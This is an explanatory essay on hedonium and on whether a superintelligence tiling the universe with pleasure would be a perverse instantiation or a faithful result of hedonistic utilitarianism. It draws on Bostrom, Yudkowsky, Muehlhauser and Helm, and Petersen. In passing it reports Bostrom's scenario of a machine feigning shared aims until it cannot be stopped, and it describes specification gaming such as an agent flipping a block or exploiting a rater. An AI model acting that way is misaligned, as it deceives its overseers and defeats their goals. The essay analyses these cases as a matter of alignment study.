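# Hedonium: a misreading of human values, or the correct result of hedonism?

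## What hedonium is, and why the same outcome gets two verdicts

Hedonium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from the resources that go into it. Nobody knows how to make it. It comes up in discussions of superintelligence, meaning an artificial agent far more capable than any human, because a powerful enough machine with the goal of maximising happiness might convert everything within its reach into hedonium. The universe would then be full of copies of whichever physical structure produces the most pleasure for the resources used. It would probably contain no people, since a human brain uses energy for many things besides feeling pleasure.

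People who agree that such a machine might do this still disagree about how to describe the result. Some say the machine would have followed its instructions literally and produced something nobody wanted. Others say it would have correctly worked out what hedonism, an old and serious theory of value, implies.

### The word and its relatives

Carl Shulman coined "hedonium" in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), a short essay on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium. Hedonistic utilitarians, who judge acts by the total of pleasure minus suffering, sometimes ask how much the world would lose if an asteroid killed everyone. The answer depends on what a spacefaring civilisation would otherwise have done with the galaxy. Shulman noted that life on Earth uses only a minute part of the Sun's output, and that very efficient computers could run software copies of animal nervous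 systems on much less energy than the animals need. One could then trim the conscious software to just the features that get the most pleasure, or the most pain, out of given hardware. Matter organised for computation was already called "computronium". Shulman called computronium optimised for pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium", and its counterpart for pain "dolorium".

A civilisation that spent any real share of its resources on either would make all human and animal life negligible in the sum. For this sort of utilitarian, the value of colonising the galaxy then comes down to roughly

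net pleasure ≈ (expected hedonium × H) − (expected dolorium × D)

where H is the pleasure that a joule buys in hedonium and D the pain that a joule buys in dolorium. Shulman's default guess was that H equals D. Evolution may have given animals worse pains than pleasures, because a deadly injury costs more in reproductive success than a single mating gains, but an engineer building hedonium is under no such pressure. In a later reply Simon Knutsson objected that the comparison leaves out the cost of designing and producing the hardware, and that hardware for pain might be the cheaper or easier kind to make.

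The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term to a wider public in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defined hedonium as "matter organized in a configuration that is optimal for the generation of pleasurable experience". This definition omits Shulman's phrase "per unit of energy", which helps explain why hedonium might look so alien. Maximizing pleasure per unit of energy means removing anything that uses energy without adding pleasure.

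"Orgasmium" and "utilitronium" are older near-synonyms of "hedonium". Contributors to the wiki of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, were already arguing in January 2011 over whether the two terms meant the same thing. In the exchange preserved in PeerInfinity's entry, *Hedonium*, one contributor held that utilitronium is matter optimised for its creator's utility and need not be sentient, whereas orgasmium has to have the experience itself. Because "utility" here means a score for how far an outcome satisfies some agent's goals, another contributor added that nobody need experience it. EA Forum's *Hedonium*, an entry on an effective altruism site, reports that some writers use "utilitronium" as another word for hedonium, while others use it for whatever a theory treats as the ultimate bearer of value, which for some utilitarians is satisfied preferences. Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium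 Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, uses it for undifferentiated bliss and concedes that the prospect appeals to almost nobody, partly because people expect that whoever became utilitronium would no longer be themselves.

LessWrong's current wiki entry, *Hedonium*, defines it as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness in constant supreme bliss. This definition is more specific than Shulman's or Bostrom's. Homogeneity and limited consciousness are guesses about what the most efficient arrangement would be. If the greatest pleasures per joule required memory, conversation and a sense of humour, hedonium would consist of minds with all of these, and people would have much less reason to be uncomfortable with it.

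### Hedonism and hedonistic utilitarianism

"Hedonism" names at least two claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* separates. Psychological hedonism is the claim that only pleasure or pain moves people to act. Evaluative hedonism is the claim that only pleasure has positive value and only pain or displeasure has negative value. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, asserted both in the opening sentences of his best-known book. The argument over hedonium depends only on the evaluative claim, which a person can accept while granting that people pursue many things besides pleasure.

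Philosophers often discuss evaluative hedonism as a theory of well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it. *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (Buscicchi 2021) calls this version prudential hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only intrinsic good for the subject and pain the only intrinsic bad. Friendship and knowledge can still be very good for people on this view, but only because they bring pleasure or prevent suffering.

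The theory has two main rivals. Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, even if they never feel the benefit. On this view, if a novelist wants readers to enjoy her last book after her death, her life goes better if they do, although she can't take pleasure in it. Objective-list theories hold that several things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship and achievement, and nearly all include pleasure. Theron Pummer (2017) observes that most pluralists about well-being accept that pleasure is good for people in its own right, so they disagree with hedonists about whether it is the only thing that is.

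Objective-list theorists and desire theorists therefore object to hedonium on different grounds. Objective-list theorists will usually admit that real hedonium would contain an enormous amount of one good, pleasure, but object that it lacks the others. Desire theorists have to ask whether hedonium has any desires at all, and will count the thwarted desires of everyone it replaced against it.

Hedonism about well-being is still some distance from a universe of hedonium. It is a theory of what is good for someone, and it leaves open how to weigh one person's good against another's, or whether creating new happy beings is any improvement. The broader form of hedonism, on which pleasure is the only thing good in itself and suffering the only thing bad in itself, closes part of the gap. Hedonistic utilitarianism closes the rest with a rule for action. Bostrom's formulation, which Haggstrom (2014),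 in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, quotes, makes an act right if and only if no other feasible act "would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering". In symbols, let P(a) be all the pleasure and S(a) all the suffering, in every mind that would exist if the agent did a. Then a is right exactly when

P(a) − S(a) ≥ P(b) − S(b) for every feasible alternative b.

The formula has no term for who feels the pleasure. An agent can raise the total by making existing beings happier or by creating new ones, and a person displaced by the new ones counts only for the pleasure and suffering that the rest of their life would have held. Suppose the agent has E joules to use, and the best available structure yields h units of pleasure per joule with no suffering. The highest total it can reach is E × h, which requires using every joule on that structure, known as hedonium.

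So the common claim that hedonism leads to hedonium is shorthand, because the conclusion also depends on adding up pleasure across minds, counting beings who do not yet exist, and maximising the total. Someone who believes that pleasure is all that makes a life good, but who cares only about people already alive, has no reason to want the galaxies converted into hedonium.

### Final goals, specifications and perverse instantiation

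A final goal is something that an agent pursues for its own sake. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives the example of a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine may mine ore, but only as a means to its final goal of making paperclips. Bostrom (2012) argued that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal can be. If he is right, we cannot count on a very intelligent machine to drop a foolish goal simply because it is intelligent.

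The specification states, in words, code or a training signal, the goal that the machine is built to pursue. The specifier is the person or group whose goal it is meant to express. Even in small tasks, the specification can easily fail to match what the specifier wants. DeepMind (2020) describes a simulated agent that is supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The agent can earn a seemingly reasonable reward, given for getting the bottom face of the red block high off the floor, by turning the block upside down. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

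Happiness is much harder to define than a stack of two blocks. Programming languages have no built-in term for it, as Bostrom notes in a passage Petersen quotes, so a programmer must define it in terms that eventually reduce to arithmetic and memory addresses. A machine that had learned the word from human writing wouldn't need such a definition, but its idea of happiness might still differ from that of the person who specified its goal.

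Bostrom calls one way of going wrong here perverse instantiation. Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* quotes his definition of it as a superintelligence "discovering some way of satisfying the criteria of its final goal" which "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal". In Bostrom's simplest example, a machine whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. Under this definition, the machine must meet the criteria of its goal, so one that tries to make people smile and fails is merely incompetent. The result must also go against what the programmers intended.

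Wolf-Brenner finds that second half too vague to use. In a 2016 game of Go, the program AlphaGo astonished its opponent and its own creators with the game's thirty-seventh move. Its creators hadn't intended that particular move, but nobody would call it perverse, since they built the program to find moves that people had missed. Wolf-Brenner suggests that writers may be conflating "unintended" with "unanticipated", and separating the two seems the right repair. A perverse outcome has to conflict with something the specifier actually wanted, not just surprise them.

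The chapter *From Croesus to Computers* (2024) uses a different test, which requires the machine to fulfil a command in an unforeseen and harmful way. The two tests give the same result for paralysed faces, but they may not for hedonium, because hedonists and their critics dispute whether it would be harmful. Bostrom's wording has the advantage of separating whether an outcome violates the specifier's intentions from whether it is bad. A universe of hedonium could violate those intentions and be the best outcome possible, or fulfil them and be a disaster. In the second case it would be a faithful consequence, meaning an outcome that follows from what the specification was meant to express, whether or not it is welcome.

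### Three verdicts in one book

*Superintelligence* describes hedonium, or something close to it, in three scenarios and treats it differently in each. In the first, a machine told to make us happy ends up looping a short recording of an ecstatic digital mind. Bostrom calls this a "bliss loop" and lists it as a perverse instantiation. In the second, a machine with hedonism as its final goal tries to fill the universe with hedonium, and the danger is that it has the wrong definition of pleasure and produces computations that feel nothing. In the third, a machine told to do whatever is morally right converts the accessible universe into hedonium because hedonistic utilitarianism turns out to be true in that scenario.

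Bostrom does not contradict himself here, because the specifiers asked for different things. But suppose one of the people who asked for happiness is a convinced hedonist, who thinks that a happy life is a pleasant one and that nothing else about it ultimately matters. They would have no obvious reason to object to the bliss loop, provided that the minds in it count as "us" and really are ecstatic. If they recoil from it anyway, they may have meant more by "happy" than pleasure. Or they may have meant only pleasure, and never considered this consequence of their theory.

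People who have thought about this give four main answers:

- Hedonium is perverse. Whoever asks a machine for happiness means something richer than pleasure by the lump, and the machine has satisfied the words against the intention.
- Hedonium is a faithful consequence of hedonism, and it is good. The recoil is a prejudice in favour of familiar kinds of life.
- Hedonium is a faithful consequence of hedonism, and it is bad, so hedonism is false. Many who argue this way hold that human values are complex and cannot be reduced to one simple principle such as pleasure.
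- What the machine builds would not be pleasure at all. Once it has cut away everything that seems inessential, nobody may be left to enjoy the result.

Some of these answers are compatible. A hedonist can accept the last one about a particular machine, and would then regret the lost pleasure more than anyone. People who call hedonium perverse and people who think it refutes hedonism often feel the same dismay at the outcome, but the first group takes that dismay as evidence about what the specifier meant, while the second takes it as evidence about what is good.

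## The case that hedonium is a perverse instantiation

Those who call hedonium a perverse instantiation claim that people who ask a machine for happiness want something hedonium would not give them. The best-known argument for this is Bostrom's bliss loop example, in which a few steps lead from an ordinary request to the loop.

### From electrodes to the bliss loop

Bostrom rejects smiles as a goal because a machine can produce them without anyone feeling good. He then supposes that the programmers somehow give the machine the goal "make us happy" directly. The machine pursues this goal by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains.

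Electrodes are still an inefficient way to maximise our pleasure. The machine could do better by uploading us, which means copying our brains in enough detail to run them as software. It could then give the software the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of the resulting ecstasy, and replay that minute endlessly on fast computers. If the minds in this loop count as "us", we would get far more pleasure from it than from electrodes, so the machine would choose it.

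At each step the machine keeps whatever contributes to the goal and discards the rest. With electrodes, people's circumstances no longer affect how they feel. Uploading makes their bodies unnecessary, and repeating one minute of experience in a loop makes the rest of their lives unnecessary too. The machine stops there only because its goal refers to "us". If the goal were pleasure in general, the machine wouldn't have to preserve anyone's mind, and it could build hedonium instead.

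Bostrom argues that a superintelligence may understand perfectly well that we didn't mean this and do it anyway, because its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what its programmers meant. It would care about their intentions only where this was useful. For example, it might use its knowledge of what they meant to pretend to share their aims until they could no longer stop it. Similarly, a tax lawyer may know exactly what a legislature intended and still use a loophole.

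This explains why a machine might knowingly build a bliss loop, but it doesn't yet show that the loop is a misreading, because a convinced hedonist might have wanted one. The loop is perverse only if the machine's idea of happiness leaves out part of what the programmers meant by it, or if they also wanted things they failed to mention.

### Writing happiness into a program

The machine's idea of happiness could easily be too thin. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines a programmer looking for a utility function, a rule that gives every possible world a score, in proportion to how much happiness it contains. One could write it as

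U(w) = the sum of h(m, t) over every mind m in world w and every moment t of its life

where h(m, t) is how happy that mind is at that moment. The sum is easy to program, but somebody has to define h in terms that the programming language contains. Bostrom points out that a philosopher's paraphrase, such as enjoying the potential inherent in human nature, is no help, because every word in it needs a definition too.

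Suppose the programmer defines h as the firing rate of certain neurons that are active when people enjoy themselves. In ordinary humans, this may track happiness quite well. But a machine built to maximise h will search arrangements of matter that nobody has seen, including tissue that consists of these neurons and little else. That tissue would score very highly whether or not it was happy in any sense the programmer would recognise.

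Convinced hedonists have this problem as well, since a programmer would have to tell the machine how to recognise pleasure and pain. Bostrom thinks this might require solving old problems in the philosophy of mind.

A mistake about pleasure would lead to something other than hedonium, because hedonium by definition contains as much pleasure as the resources allow. To show that hedonium itself would be perverse, one has to argue that people want things other than pleasure.

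### Complexity of value

The most influential argument that hedonium is a perverse instantiation comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote some of the earliest detailed warnings about superintelligence. He thinks that human values are complex. Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* explains this as high Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses will almost always have to contain the results themselves. If human values are more like the coin tosses, no short rule can capture them. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) concludes that building an AI that reliably brings about a good future is possible but not simple, and that its designers should have it learn human values in detail.

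Supporters of the thesis often begin with a list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list comes from *Ethics*, a textbook by the philosopher William Frankena that Yudkowsky cites. It includes pleasure and happiness, along with life, health, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love, fairness, achievement, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation. None of these looks like a special case of another.

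Some supporters add a mathematical reason to expect complexity. There are 2^80 times as many strings of 1,000 bytes as there are strings of 990 bytes, so almost no 1,000-byte string has a description even ten bytes shorter than itself. If it takes 1,000 bytes to write down our values, it would be a remarkable coincidence if a slogan could also express them. But this assumes our values resemble a random string. Hedonists think a single principle explains our many attachments, much as a few physical laws explain many phenomena, and the counting argument can't rule this out.

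A better argument tests the hedonist's claim that people want freedom, for instance, only because it leads to pleasure. The test is to look for a way to produce even more pleasure without freedom. Anyone who wants freedom purely as a means should be glad to swap it for a more effective one. If they would still miss it, they wanted it for its own sake.

The same test helps explain why freedom and happiness so often go together in practice. A weak happiness maximiser can do little to control people's brains directly. If total happiness rises when people become slightly freer, it will promote freedom, and observers may conclude that it values freedom. A powerful one can choose any physically possible combination of freedom and brain control. If total happiness is highest with maximum control and no freedom, it will choose that. A happiness maximiser could therefore do a great deal of good while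 it was weak, and we could infer little from its record about what it would do later.

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a real conversation that works as a test of this kind. The futurist Greg Stock predicted that pills would replace the joy of scientific discovery and be so much more fun that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take one. He wants to make discoveries as well as enjoy them. He would also be disturbed if people fell in love with mindless simulations, even if they never found out.

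He thinks the full value of a discovery requires both a real discovery and someone who takes joy in it. He asks himself whether he would value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room that nobody ever entered, and says no. He therefore agrees with hedonists that a lifeless universe has no value, but he thinks full value requires something besides experience.

The essay also sets a demanding standard for the claim that people want only happiness. Happiness could play a part in every decision, and even be the most important consideration every time, without being the only thing people want. For example, a writer who takes ibuprofen for a headache is glad to be rid of the pain, but also wants to get on with writing.

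In a comment under *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, one reader objects that Yudkowsky's final reason is still happiness. If he values discovery and other people don't, the reader argues, valuing it must make him happy. But this makes "happiness" a name for whatever someone's final reason is. In that sense, the pill would not make Yudkowsky happy, and giving him a bliss loop would be an even plainer misreading of his request for happiness.

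Another critic, in the LessWrong thread *This may be a minor nit, but… is this forum collectively anti-orgasmium*, thinks Yudkowsky is making the same mistake as a dying patient who refuses antibiotics because she wants to keep her body natural. According to the critic, he declares discovery to be an end because he can't stand the idea that it is only a means to happiness. The comparison may be fair, but a machine that gave Yudkowsky the pill would still be acting against his wishes, just as a doctor who secretly gave the patient antibiotics would be acting against hers, however foolish they were.

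### Why one missing value might be enough

*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) denies that a machine that got most human values right would be likely to produce a mostly good future. Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, by which he means the desire not to keep doing the same thing. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind knows which feelings people enjoy but not that these feelings are supposed to be about something, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third mind makes real discoveries, but there is nobody there to enjoy them. Alignment Forum compares this to getting nine of the ten digits in a phone number right, which does not connect you to someone who is 90% similar to your friend.

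Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not necessarily get bored of repetition. He draws on a standard problem in AI, the trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far. Most agents that simply maximise a score would explore only while it was useful, then repeat the best option indefinitely. Humans desire a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, but he regards this as an accident of how evolution built us, and a machine could pursue a high score without sharing that desire.

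Hedonium, as people usually picture it, would lack both boredom and any connection between feelings and the outside world. The examples therefore make a good case that many people would be appalled by it. They give weaker support to the general claim that almost any missing value is fatal. The essay mostly states that conclusion, and Yudkowsky admits that a full defence would draw on about three quarters of his writing for the blog Overcoming Bias. Fragility also depends on how much power the agent has. Plenty of people have little taste for novelty and live perfectly good lives, partly because they lack the power to remake the world to suit themselves.

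### A machine told to maximise pleasure

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever consistent moral principles we give it across the entire universe. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly what people tell it. If we gave it hedonistic utilitarianism, it would fill the universe with identical copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. The genie is dangerous because it is extremely powerful and takes its instructions literally, and they expect a superintelligent machine to share both traits.

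They then consider two definitions of pleasure for such a machine. The first comes from neuroscience. According to research they cite, pleasure is not itself a sensation but a "gloss" that brain regions called hedonic hotspots add to sensations. A machine given this definition might add as much gloss as possible to everything people feel. Or it might rewire everyone so that lying motionless on the ground was the most wonderful experience in the world, since this is easy to arrange.

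The second definition is broader and covers anything that works as a reward signal, in a brain or a computer. In many learning programs, the reward signal is a number that the program is built to increase. A machine using this definition could make trillions of tiny minds, each pushing its number as high as possible.

Other simple goals can fail in similar ways. A machine designed to minimise human suffering could painlessly kill everyone. One designed to satisfy as many human desires as possible could change our desires so that we wanted only to lie quietly on the ground. These examples suggest that hedonism is only part of the problem, and that giving a very powerful and literal machine almost any simple goal would end badly.

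Muehlhauser and Helm take our dislike of worlds that maximise pleasure as a sign that we value other things too. They don't want to rely on intuition alone, so they turn to psychology and neuroscience. In one experiment, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The researchers then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the men to explain their choice, but sometimes secretly swapped it for the other. Very few of the men noticed. The rest explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and some praised the smile when they had actually chosen a woman with a solemn expression. In another study, researchers showed the command "walk" to only the right hemisphere of a patient whose brain hemispheres had been disconnected. He got up, and when asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge.

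Research in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, suggests that the brain assigns value in at least two ways. One is habit, which favours whatever has brought rewards in the past. The other is planning, which involves picturing possible outcomes and working towards them. The brain may also add up separate values for different properties of a thing, and it tends to judge things relative to a shifting reference point, such as what a person already owns.

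All this is good evidence that human values are hard to specify. People can't just introspect and report what they want, and neuroscientists have not found a tidy list of values in the brain. But it is much weaker evidence that people ultimately value many things. A chess program may weigh hundreds of features of a position to serve the single goal of winning, and a brain might use equally complicated machinery to pursue pleasure alone.

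The photograph experiment also weakens the argument from intuition. If people invent reasons for liking a face, they may be wrong about why they dislike hedonium. They may say that it lacks friendship and knowledge when they are really put off by how strange it is. People with bad reasons for refusing the bliss loop would still refuse it, but their first reaction is a poor guide to what they would want after thinking about it for longer.

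### Five goods and three ways to combine them

How bad hedonium looks to someone with several values depends on how those values combine. Suppose a specifier cares about pleasure, knowledge, friendship, freedom and variety, and scores each from 0 to 1. Hedonium gets 1 for pleasure and 0 for everything else. A future full of people who lead happy and varied lives gets 0.8 for each.

| How the scores combine | Hedonium | Rich future |
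|---|---|---|
| Pleasure alone | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average of the five | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Product of the five | 0 | about 0.33 |

A hedonist looks only at the first row and prefers hedonium. Hedonium's pleasure raises its average, but the average is still low. With the product, a single zero makes the total zero, so hedonium is worth no more than an empty universe.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) use the product in a toy model of how good the future could be. They draw each factor independently at random between 0 and 1, then multiply the factors to get the future's value. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the expected product is only (1/2)^5, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth about 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible future, is worth about 0.48. So a future that beats three quarters of the alternatives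 achieves only about 7% of the best feasible value. The rich future in the table, at 0.33, would beat more than 99% of the futures in the model.

Ordinary lives make the model somewhat plausible. Moorhouse and MacAskill point to people whose lives are going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. Such a life may be closer in quality to the median life than to the best ones. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that a discovery must be both real and enjoyed to have its full value.

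But the product is a very harsh rule. Most people who think pleasure is good in itself would say that a universe containing one contented mouse is at least slightly better than an empty one, yet the product gives both zero. Replacing hedonium's zeros with 0.1 raises its total only to 0.0001.

The average avoids this problem but has another if pleasure has no upper limit. In the table, the rich future's five scores add up to 4. If hedonium's pleasure score could rise above 1, hedonium would score higher than the rich future once its pleasure score passed 4, five times as much pleasure as the rich future contains. Hedonium is by definition the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so this might not be difficult. People who value several things and add them up could therefore end up preferring hedonium. To avoid this, they have to limit how much pleasure can contribute, or hold that pleasure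 is worth less when the other goods are missing.

The toy model doesn't settle which goods belong in the calculation. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. Someone who thinks that well-being includes knowledge and friendship might say that this future has lost almost everything of value. But if only conscious experience matters, the rich future could be the tragedy, because it spends enormous resources on things other than bliss. The arithmetic shows that a specifier who multiplies several goods would be horrified by hedonium, but it doesn't show that multiplying them is right.

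### Human desires and the moral good

An obvious objection is that what is morally good might be simple even if human desires are extremely complex. Our desires come from evolution, culture and personal history, and there is no reason the good should reflect these accidents. Perhaps pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and our attachment to freedom and real discoveries is a useful habit we mistake for insight.

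The objection is right that a fact about what people want is not automatically a fact about what is good. Muehlhauser and Helm say they don't wish to enter the debate about what grounds morality. They also suggest that our values might become simpler if we knew more and had more of the desires we wish we had, so their proposal for machine ethics allows that reflection could lead us to hedonism.

But whether hedonium is a perverse instantiation depends on what the people who set the goal intended, so it could be the best possible outcome and still be perverse. Similarly, a builder who is asked to repair your house and instead replaces it with a better one hasn't done what you asked.

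Yudkowsky's more ambitious reply is that anyone who wants to improve on human morality needs a criterion of improvement, and that this criterion will also be found in human brains. People who want to replace parochial human values with pleasure are therefore relying on a human value too. This seems true, but it is a weak objection to hedonism, because human brains also contain things that are neither complex nor parochial, such as the rules of arithmetic.

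The objection is stronger when the specifiers told the machine to do whatever is morally right. In that case they deliberately asked for something that may differ from what they want, so if hedonistic utilitarianism is true, they can't call hedonium a misreading just because it disappoints them.

### Can a machine learn what happiness means?

A different objection is that Bostrom's example is out of date. He imagined programmers writing a definition of happiness by hand. Language models learn from huge quantities of human writing, and acquire a much richer concept of happiness than anyone could write in code. They have acquired this concept long before becoming superintelligent, so perhaps programmers could use it as part of the machine's goal.

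Readers of Bostrom disagree about whether this answers him. Some say it obviously doesn't, because he never claimed that the machine would fail to understand us. He wrote that it may well know we didn't want a bliss loop. The machine builds one anyway because its knowledge of what we meant plays no part in its goal. On this reading, a model that can write a thoughtful essay on happiness has shown only the kind of understanding Bostrom already granted.

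Others reply that the timing matters. In Bostrom's story, the programmers have to set the goal before a good understanding of happiness appears, and it appears in a machine already too powerful to correct. They presumably settle for a bad definition because they have nothing better. If a good concept of happiness is available while people can still change the machine's goals, they can avoid this mistake. One could say that the machine in Bostrom's story misunderstood us when it acquired its goal, even if it understood us perfectly afterwards.

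This second argument identifies a real change, but it is easy to overstate. Human brains have always contained a good concept of happiness, and nobody knew how to make a machine pursue it. Having the concept in a computer helps only if there is a reliable way to make it the machine's goal. If programmers rewarded a machine whenever a language model rated an outcome as happy, the machine might look for strange outcomes that the model rated highly by mistake. Yudkowsky raised a similar worry about Bill Hibbard's proposal to have machines learn happiness from people's expressions, warning that such machines might fill space with tiny smiley faces. Even those who think language models have changed the problem accept that this kind of naive training would give bad results, and claim only that the problem now looks tricky rather than impossible.

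A learned concept of happiness might also leave the question of hedonium open, because human writing about happiness, even taken as a whole, may contain no agreed answer to whether a bliss loop counts. It includes the works of both hedonists and their critics, and ordinary talk about happiness rarely involves minds that last for one minute.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to directly test how current models interpret an open-ended goal of maximising happiness. Asking a model whether people would want a bliss loop would not be enough, because Bostrom already allows that the machine could answer correctly. An informative experiment would have to compare the model's answers with its behaviour when it is optimising a happiness score and a thinner interpretation of the goal would be easier to satisfy.

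Petersen gives a more philosophical reason for hope, arguing that a machine which must learn its final goal will have to reason about it, and that this reasoning may lead it towards ethics. Even the goal of maximising paperclips leaves many questions open, such as whether an object counts as a paperclip if it is twenty nanometres long and could never hold paper, or if the machine has already used up all the paper and the people who might have clipped it. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the machine must answer some of them itself.

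It is unclear how a machine could learn its final goal. Learning requires a standard for telling better answers from worse ones, but if the machine judges its final goal by some further standard, that standard seems to be its real final goal. Petersen suggests that the standard could be coherence, meaning how well all of the machine's beliefs and possible goals fit together, with none of them beyond question.

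Petersen then asks which goals have to fit together. A machine will want its future versions to continue its projects. Because software is easy to copy and modify, there is no sharp line between a future version of the machine and a separate descendant. If the machine expects its successors to inherit its goals, it should see itself as a successor too, inheriting goals from its designers. The designers' goals overlap with other people's, so the machine ends up looking for a coherent set of goals that takes account of everyone. Petersen thinks this would be ethical reasoning, or something close to it. Such a machine would ask why people want to be happy, and might well find that a bliss loop doesn't fit with the other things they care about.

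The step from successors to predecessors is the weakest part of the argument. I may want my descendants to continue my work without feeling any obligation to continue my grandparents' work. People know that sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, and most use contraception without thinking they have misunderstood their own goals. A machine could know just as clearly why its designers built it and regard this as a fact about its history.

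Petersen himself put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30%. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) calls this earlier argument "pretty cold" comfort and describes another danger, "thinkful wishing". Whereas people engaged in wishful thinking adjust their beliefs to match their desires, in thinkful wishing they adjust their desires to match what they can easily get, as when someone who can't reach the grapes decides they never wanted them. A machine still working out what "happiness" means would be under similar pressure to settle on an interpretation that is easy to satisfy, such as a number it can raise.

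His original argument also has an exception for goals that programmers can specify completely, because the machine then has nothing left to learn about the goal and no need to consult anyone's intentions. Pleasure defined as a reward signal might be such a goal, and this definition leads to trillions of tiny minds in Muehlhauser and Helm's example. If pleasure is much harder to define, a machine asked to maximise it would have more to learn and more reason to consider whether the people who asked for it wanted something else.

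## The case that hedonium is what hedonism correctly asks for

A machine can have an exact model of what pleasure is, and of what the person who set its goal meant by it, and still build nothing but bliss loops. It will do so if that person is a hedonistic utilitarian and the loops turn out to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources.

### How a total leads to tiling

Suppose a machine has 1,000,000 units of resources and can build two things. A simulated human life requires 1,000 units of resources and contains 10 units of pleasure, after subtracting the suffering in it. A bliss loop requires 10 units of resources and contains 8 units of pleasure.

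| How the machine spends its budget | What it builds | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| All on lives | 1,000 lives | 10,000 |
| Half on each | 500 lives and 50,000 loops | 405,000 |
| All on loops | 100,000 loops | 800,000 |

A life contains more pleasure than a loop, but it uses resources that could run 100 loops, which together contain 800 units. The machine can therefore gain 790 units by replacing any life in its plan with loops, and it can keep improving the plan this way until no lives are left.

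The same reasoning works for any number of designs. Let design i contain p_i units of pleasure and cost c_i, let n_i be the number of copies, and let B be the budget. The machine has to maximise

p_1 n_1 + p_2 n_2 + … subject to c_1 n_1 + c_2 n_2 + … ≤ B

Each unit of resources used on design i produces p_i / c_i units of pleasure, so the machine produces the most pleasure by using all its resources on the design with the highest ratio. The second-best design gets nothing, even if it is only slightly worse. People call this tiling the universe because copies of one structure cover everything, like tiles on a floor.

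Knutsson's complaint that Shulman ignored the resources needed to design the hardware matters less as the budget grows. In this example, the machine could use 987,500 units to work out how to make the first loop. The remaining 12,500 would be enough for 1,250 loops, which together would have as much pleasure as 1,000 lives.

The person who specified the goal wanted the greatest total of pleasure over suffering, and the machine produced it without exploiting a loophole in the specification. If the result surprises them, it is because they hadn't worked out what would maximize that total.

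Pearce accepts the derivation, although he hopes for something else. In a posting in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), he says that conversion into utilitronium is, on the face of it, the "inescapable outcome" of applying classical (that is, hedonistic) utilitarianism on a cosmic scale. He adds that if he expected a sudden explosion of machine intelligence and didn't want to become utilitronium, he might regard classical utilitarians who work on AI as a severe existential risk.

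Pearce very tentatively predicts a future of "gradients" of bliss, in which minds still feel better at some times than at others, but within a much higher range than ours. He thinks a wave of utilitronium might eventually follow. In the example above, each of these minds would need 800 units of pleasure, 80 times as much as an ordinary simulated life, to match what bliss loops could produce with the same resources.

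He has also suggested a compromise in which existing minds keep a region for themselves and hedonium fills the space around it. If this region took 1% of the budget in the example, total pleasure would fall by just under 1%. Many hedonists might happily accept that loss in exchange for peace with everyone else, but a machine that only maximised total pleasure would not.

### What makes the result uniform

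The uniformity comes from counting the hundred-thousandth loop as much as the first, and from assuming that every loop takes the same amount of resources to build. If loops took more resources to build as a rare material ran out, the machine would eventually switch to another design.

The machine might also switch to simulating lives if extra copies were worth less. Suppose each further copy of a recording has 1% less value than the one before, while every simulated life is different and keeps its full value. If the machine had only one recording, it would stop after 437 copies, because the same resources would then produce more value in a life, and it would use more than 99% of its resources on lives. But if it had 1,000 different recordings, it could run each one 100 times and achieve a value of about 507,000, compared to 10,000 from lives alone. So under this rule, the machine might still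 run only bliss loops, with more variety among them, and simulate no people.

Each copy feels as good as the original, so a hedonist would need a reason to discount the copies. One possible reason is that running the same recording twice creates no additional pleasure, but this is a claim about minds rather than about value.

Even if total value has a limit, the world with the most pleasure is still the best one as long as value keeps rising with pleasure, however slowly. If the results of its choices were certain, a machine would still build only loops. A hard cap would change this. If pleasure beyond 10,000 units added no value, 1,000 lives would be as good as 100,000 loops. The machine could also build 1,250 loops to reach the cap and use the rest of its budget for anything else that mattered, although a hedonist thinks nothing else does.

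Valuing variety for its own sake would also prevent a uniform result, but it would mean giving up hedonism. Hedonism already counts any pleasure that variety causes. If boredom made a loop less pleasant, the machine could add some novelty or remove the capacity for boredom, whichever took fewer resources.

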